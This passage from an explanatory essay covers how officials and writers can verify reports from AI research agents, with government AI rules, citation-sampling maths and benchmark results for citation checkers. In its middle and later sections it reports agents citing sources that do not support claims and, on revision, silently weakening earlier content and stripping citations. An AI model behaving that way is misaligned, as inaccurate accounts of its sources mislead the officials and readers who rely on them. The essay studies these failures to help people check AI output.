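Australia also plans contract clauses that hold consultants fully responsible for their work whether or not they used AI, the Oberon Review reports. By December 2025 the finance department was reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers and asking other departments whether they had concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). A firm may worry more about losing government work than about refunding A$97,587. Canada now requires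 bidders to disclose every intended use of AI, according to iAfrica, and can assess the risks before or after it awards a contract.

Rules for civil servants are looser. *Research and information gathering*, guidance from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, gives the example of Alex, an official who has to summarise a difficult report. If the report contains no sensitive information, Alex may upload it to a public AI tool and ask it to explain unfamiliar terms and help with the structure. He should then ask experts whether the summary is accurate. Whether he tells readers he used AI depends on what his team expects.

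This is a sensible use of the technology. Alex has one document, so the tool doesn't have to find or combine sources, and he can ask it questions, which may have helped the readers in Chan and colleagues' study. The weak point is relying on an expert to check the summary, because an adviser with a deadline that afternoon may not have one to ask, and an expert who hasn't read the report can spot a false statement but not a missing caveat.

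The finance department requires more disclosure from its own staff. According to Digital Watch's *Australian Finance Department releases internal AI guidance*, they must disclose AI use if the material significantly influences a decision, readers could reasonably think a person wrote it, no subject expert has reviewed it, or the law or ethics require disclosure. Most AI-written briefings would meet at least one of these conditions. Under this rule, the education adviser would have to tell her minister that an agent wrote the section on watermarks, and the minister could ask whether anyone had read the studies.

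Governments also decide which tools their staff may use. Australia's Department of Finance gives its staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general-purpose assistant, in its internal systems. It uses the country's ethical principles for AI to rate each proposed use of AI as low, medium or high risk, and refuses any that would still carry a medium or high risk after safeguards. An official can't infer from a low rating that a tool will find the right studies or report them correctly.

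No rule of this kind can make up for an official's lack of time. Pasting a paragraph from an AI report into a briefing takes a few seconds, while finding and reading the relevant part of one cited study takes perhaps half an hour. An official who has an hour for the whole briefing will be tempted to skip the reading. Officials can rely on the tools more safely when a mistake would be easy to fix, for example when learning the vocabulary of a subject, listing studies for a colleague to read, or preparing questions for an expert.

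### The slower human route

Officials working on AI policy can instead consult the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it poses and how to manage them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chairs it. About a hundred experts contribute, and a panel nominated by some 30 governments and several international bodies advises on the drafts. An official who cites the report can name the people responsible for a claim, and critics can question them.

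The disadvantage is that such a review is slow to produce. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. AI changed too quickly for a yearly report, so the team published two shorter updates in October and November 2025. Even an update takes time to write and review, and a minister may need a new finding within days. A long review written for many governments also can't cover every narrow question, such as whether a particular school system should buy a watermark detector.

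The adviser could combine the two by taking the established findings from the expert report, noting when its evidence ends, and using an AI tool to look for later studies and research on her own question. She would then have a short list of new claims to check instead of a whole report. If she had time to open only three papers before the deadline, she could choose those that would change her advice.

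## How much checking does an AI report need?

Three papers are a small fraction of what a research agent cites. In tests by Rao and colleagues, OpenAI's agent gave an average of 41.2 web addresses per question and Google's gave 113.1. If it takes three minutes to open a page and look for the claim, a full check takes about two hours for OpenAI's report and nearly six for Google's.

Three minutes per source is an assumption, and it is optimistic for research papers. That is long enough to search a page for a number, but not to work out whether the number means what the report claims. At half an hour per source, the two reports would take about 21 and 57 hours to check. Counting web addresses also understates the work, because a report can cite one page for several claims. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) tested a citation checker on papers with a median of 39 references and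 about 60 claims that cited them.

Few people check this much. In a survey in *GhostCite* (2026), 77% of 30 peer reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 13 of 75 researchers admitted citing AI-suggested papers without reading them.

People who do check AI reports also make mistakes. In *DeepFact* (2026), PhD-level experts checked claims from AI reports on questions in their own specialties. The experts knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests, but they labelled only 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

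### What a random sample can show

Someone without two hours can check a random sample of the citations. If a share p of them is unsupported, each check has a 1 − p chance of landing on a supported one, so the chance that n checks find no unsupported citations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives the smallest n that brings this chance below 5%.

| Share of citations unsupported | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Time at three minutes each |
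|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 15 minutes |
| 20% | 14 | 42 minutes |
| 10% | 29 | about 1.5 hours |
| 5% | 59 | about 3 hours |
| 1% | 299 | about 15 hours |

The formula assumes that the report has many more citations than the reader checks. A short report needs fewer checks. If four of 40 citations are unsupported, 21 checks are enough.

These numbers also apply only if the checker recognises every unsupported citation. If the checker recognises only 60% of them, a report with 10% unsupported citations looks like one with 6%, and the number of checks needed rises from 29 to 49.

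In the PwC tests, between 23% and 61% of the citations from commercial models failed the fact check. At those rates, a reader who checks a dozen citations will almost always find a failure, so finding one doesn't suggest that the report is worse than usual. Counting the failures is more useful, because a report with one failure in 12 checks is probably much better than a report with six.

Finding no errors in a sample of citations doesn't show that the rest are correct. If a reader checks 29 of Google's 113 addresses at random and finds nothing wrong, as many as nine of the other 84 could plausibly still be bad. If only one citation in the report is false, the sample has a 26% chance (29/113) of including it. Sampling can help a reader decide whether to use a report, but any claim the reader intends to repeat needs its own check.

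The sample has to be random. The first few citations may support background facts that are easy to get right, so it is better to number all the citations and pick some with a random number generator. Answers that seem sound also need checking, because Jeong found no detectable link between citing the wrong paper and whether the answer was otherwise well grounded.

### Finding what is missing

A sample drawn from the report, however large, can't include a study that the report left out. To find missing studies, the adviser needs information from outside the report.

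The easiest way for a reader to check a report's coverage is to list papers she already knows should appear, ideally before she opens the report. If she lists four and the report cites only two, its coverage is probably poor. Citing all four is weaker evidence of good coverage, because the papers an outsider knows tend to be famous, and the tools often favour famous papers. The list is a better test if it includes a recent paper, an obscure one, and one that contradicts the expected answer.

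A second tool can find missing papers and give a rough idea of how many remain. In the cardiology test by Di Febo and colleagues, the human reviews contained 42 relevant studies and ChatGPT-5 found 36, with 24 in common. The reviews therefore contained two thirds (24/36) of the relevant studies ChatGPT-5 found. If they also contained two thirds of all the relevant studies, the total would be 42 ÷ 2/3 = 63. The two sources together found 54, which would leave about nine that neither found.

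This estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. If both favour well-cited papers, their results will overlap heavily and the literature will look smaller than it is. An AI tool and a keyword search are therefore a better pair than two AI tools that use the same index.

An expert may spot a gap in minutes, especially if asked what is missing rather than whether the report is correct. Readers of the AI safety database, for example, noticed that forum posts were missing.

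### What software checks well

Software is good at checking whether a work exists because it only has to compare the reference with a database. In *AI-Powered Citation Auditing* (Janse van Rensburg, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked the 916 references in a doctoral thesis in 90 minutes, or about six seconds each. Janse van Rensburg compares this with "months" of manual review but did not time one. If a person spent three minutes on each reference, the work would take about 46 hours.

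In the audit of 24 published papers, the software could not verify roughly 100 of the 1,212 references (about 8%), but it classed only three to five as fabricated. Most of the unverified references were probably to real works that were missing from the databases or cited with small errors, and someone would still have to look them up.

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared several checkers on 3,356 references from real sources, 467 of which were fabricated or had wrong details. The paper's own program caught 444 of the 467 and wrongly flagged 149 of the 2,889 genuine references, for an accuracy of 94.9%. Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 84.3%, GPT-5.2 55.9%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector, 55.7%. These three caught most of the bad references, but they were less accurate than a program that called every reference genuine, which would have scored 86.1%.

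How often GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged genuine references depended heavily on the test. It flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 genuine references here, but none of the 3,586 in another set, where the researchers had made the false references by altering real ones. Shi and colleagues found that general-purpose chatbots did not reliably search even when told to. Asking a chatbot whether references are real is therefore a poor substitute for using a program that looks each one up.

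Even a good checker produces many false alarms when most references are genuine. If a report has 41 references and one is fabricated, the *CiteAudit* program would probably flag that one and about two genuine ones. Looking up three references takes a few minutes, so the program still saves time, but a flag alone is not enough reason to accuse an author.

Like Shi and colleagues, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) tested their own product in *Source or It Didn't Happen*. Their checker, CiteTracer, flagged 929 of 957 references that conference organisers had identified as fabricated and marked the other 28 for a person to examine. That set contained no genuine references, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. In a separate test with artificial errors, CiteTracer wrongly labelled about 3% of genuine references as fabricated. Users also have to check all blog posts, code repositories and forum threads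 by hand, which would include much of the AI safety literature.

Software, such as the script that Al Kalbani and colleagues used in the storm study, can also check exact quotations. But a claim can still go beyond the exact quotation that accompanies it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which examines clinical answers that quote guidelines, uses a separate LLM judge to decide whether each claim overstates the quoted passage or adds to it.

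### What software checks badly

Judging whether a source supports a claim is much harder. Mocan and colleagues' program extracts each sentence with a citation, looks for the cited paper, and has GPT-5.6 Terra find the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the sentence fully, partly or not at all. The median run took 11 minutes. On eight manuscripts, the program's verdict matched a human annotator's 71% of the time. In most disagreements, the program found only partial support where the annotator found full support. The manuscripts had few bad citations and only one annotator, so the test provides little evidence of how well the program catches serious errors.

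The program also has to obtain the paper. It found the full text of 86% of references in computer science but only 35% in biomedicine. For some paywalled papers, it retrieved only the first pages and then reported that the source did not support the claim, so a user could wrongly conclude that the citation was false.

The most common weakness is accepting a source because it is on the right topic. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested 14 model configurations on altered citations in American legal documents. The models caught 93% to 100% of the errors when the citation pointed to an unrelated case, but when it pointed to the wrong page of the right case, they caught only 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in legal briefs.

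With a stricter prompt, the models caught more errors but also flagged more valid citations. The same tradeoff appeared between models. In court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37% of the wrong pages and flagged 4% of the valid citations, while GPT-4o caught 61% and flagged 35%. Some of the altered pages may have supported the claim by chance, since lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the intended labels 84% to 88% of the time. That could explain some of the models' apparent failures, but not most.

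A support checker is more useful for finding claims that need a closer look than for giving a final verdict on them. *GANDR* (2026) compared an AI checker with two people on 148 legal claims. The checker found 87.5% of the claims that needed attention, and 80% of those it flagged did need it. But its verdict, such as "partly supported" or "wrong source", matched the people's only 46% of the time.

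People can review work faster with help from software. In *FactReview* (2026), reviewers working alone found 5.6 problems per paper in 96 minutes. Reviewers who received a report from the FactReview software found 9.4 in 25 minutes, including the time spent checking its evidence. They were reviewing research papers, so the gain may differ for an AI report.

These checkers all compare a claim with the source cited for it, so they can't tell whether nine studies outweigh three, or whether the cited study is the weakest in its field. Janse van Rensburg acknowledges that a program that reads only abstracts also can't judge whether a citation represents a nuanced argument fairly. The reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) were reluctant to rely fully on AI, and some proposed giving people and software different checks. The test results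 support that division. Software can look up every reference and compare every quotation, which leaves people more time to judge context and the weight of the evidence.

### Revisions can undo the checking

A user who finds a mistake often asks the agent to fix it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, tested how such requests affect the rest of the report. They had five research agents write reports, scored each report against a list of points it should cover, and then asked for changes. A language model wrote the requests to resemble those of real users.

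The agents carried out over 90% of the requests, but they also damaged other parts of the report. When asked to fix one missing or inadequate point, they weakened or removed an average of 31% of the points the report had already covered. Even when the request was about format, such as adding bullet points, they damaged 21%.

The citations usually got worse too. Perplexity's agent did worst, returning a report with no citations 68% of the time when told only to reflect on its report and revise it. Later revisions could also undo earlier fixes. This agent's reports contained 90% of the requested changes after the first revision, but only 66% of all the changes requested so far by the third.

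Two remedies helped with coverage but not with citations. Revision by OpenAI's agent damaged 30% of points. Turning the request into a detailed editing plan cut that to 16%, and giving the revision to a separate model cut it to 11%. But the share of cited claims supported by their sources fell by 26 percentage points with the editing plan and 30 with the separate model, compared with 22 with neither.

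The agents were 2025 systems, and the OpenAI agent ran on o4-mini. The stronger o3 version still damaged 19% of points in a test on ten questions. Newer agents may do better, but until someone tests them, users should assume that any check made before a revision no longer holds.

Correcting a wrong figure by hand is safer than asking the agent to do it. If the report needs larger changes, it is better to request them all at once, because the agents did less damage when a request covered several points. A program that compares the old and new versions can then show which passages and citations changed, so the user doesn't have to check the whole report again.

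### Matching the effort to the use

Someone who uses a report only to choose what to read needs to check very little. A wrong summary may lead them to open an irrelevant paper, but they will still learn from the paper itself. Omissions matter more, so spending ten minutes with a second search tool is more useful than checking citations.

A reader who wants background knowledge, such as the main terms and disagreements in a field, can check a random sample of a dozen citations in about 36 minutes. If half of them fail, the reader should look for a review written by people. If one fails, the report is probably good enough for background, but its exact figures are still provisional.

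Anything a writer publishes from an AI report needs a complete check. The writer should open the source for each claim, read the relevant part, and trace the claim back to the original study if the source is a review. A reference checker can then go through the final reference list. Errors in published work can spread widely. Mocan and colleagues cite a 2009 analysis by Greenberg, which found that an unsubstantiated claim about muscle damage gained authority as it passed through a network of 242 papers.

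If a report will inform a decision, someone should also search for what it missed, especially evidence against the preferred option. They should read the most important studies in full and, if possible, ask an expert what is missing. For a systematic review that will guide medical treatment, Cochrane's conditions for using AI are a suitable minimum.

The adviser doesn't have to check all 41 addresses to meet this standard. If her one-page briefing contains ten statements, she can quickly check all of them in 30 minutes. Reading the relevant parts of two studies that could change her advice takes another hour. If she has only an hour, she can check five statements and read the relevant parts of one of those studies in about 45 minutes, then spend the remaining time searching for contrary evidence. She can leave the five unchecked statements out of the briefing.
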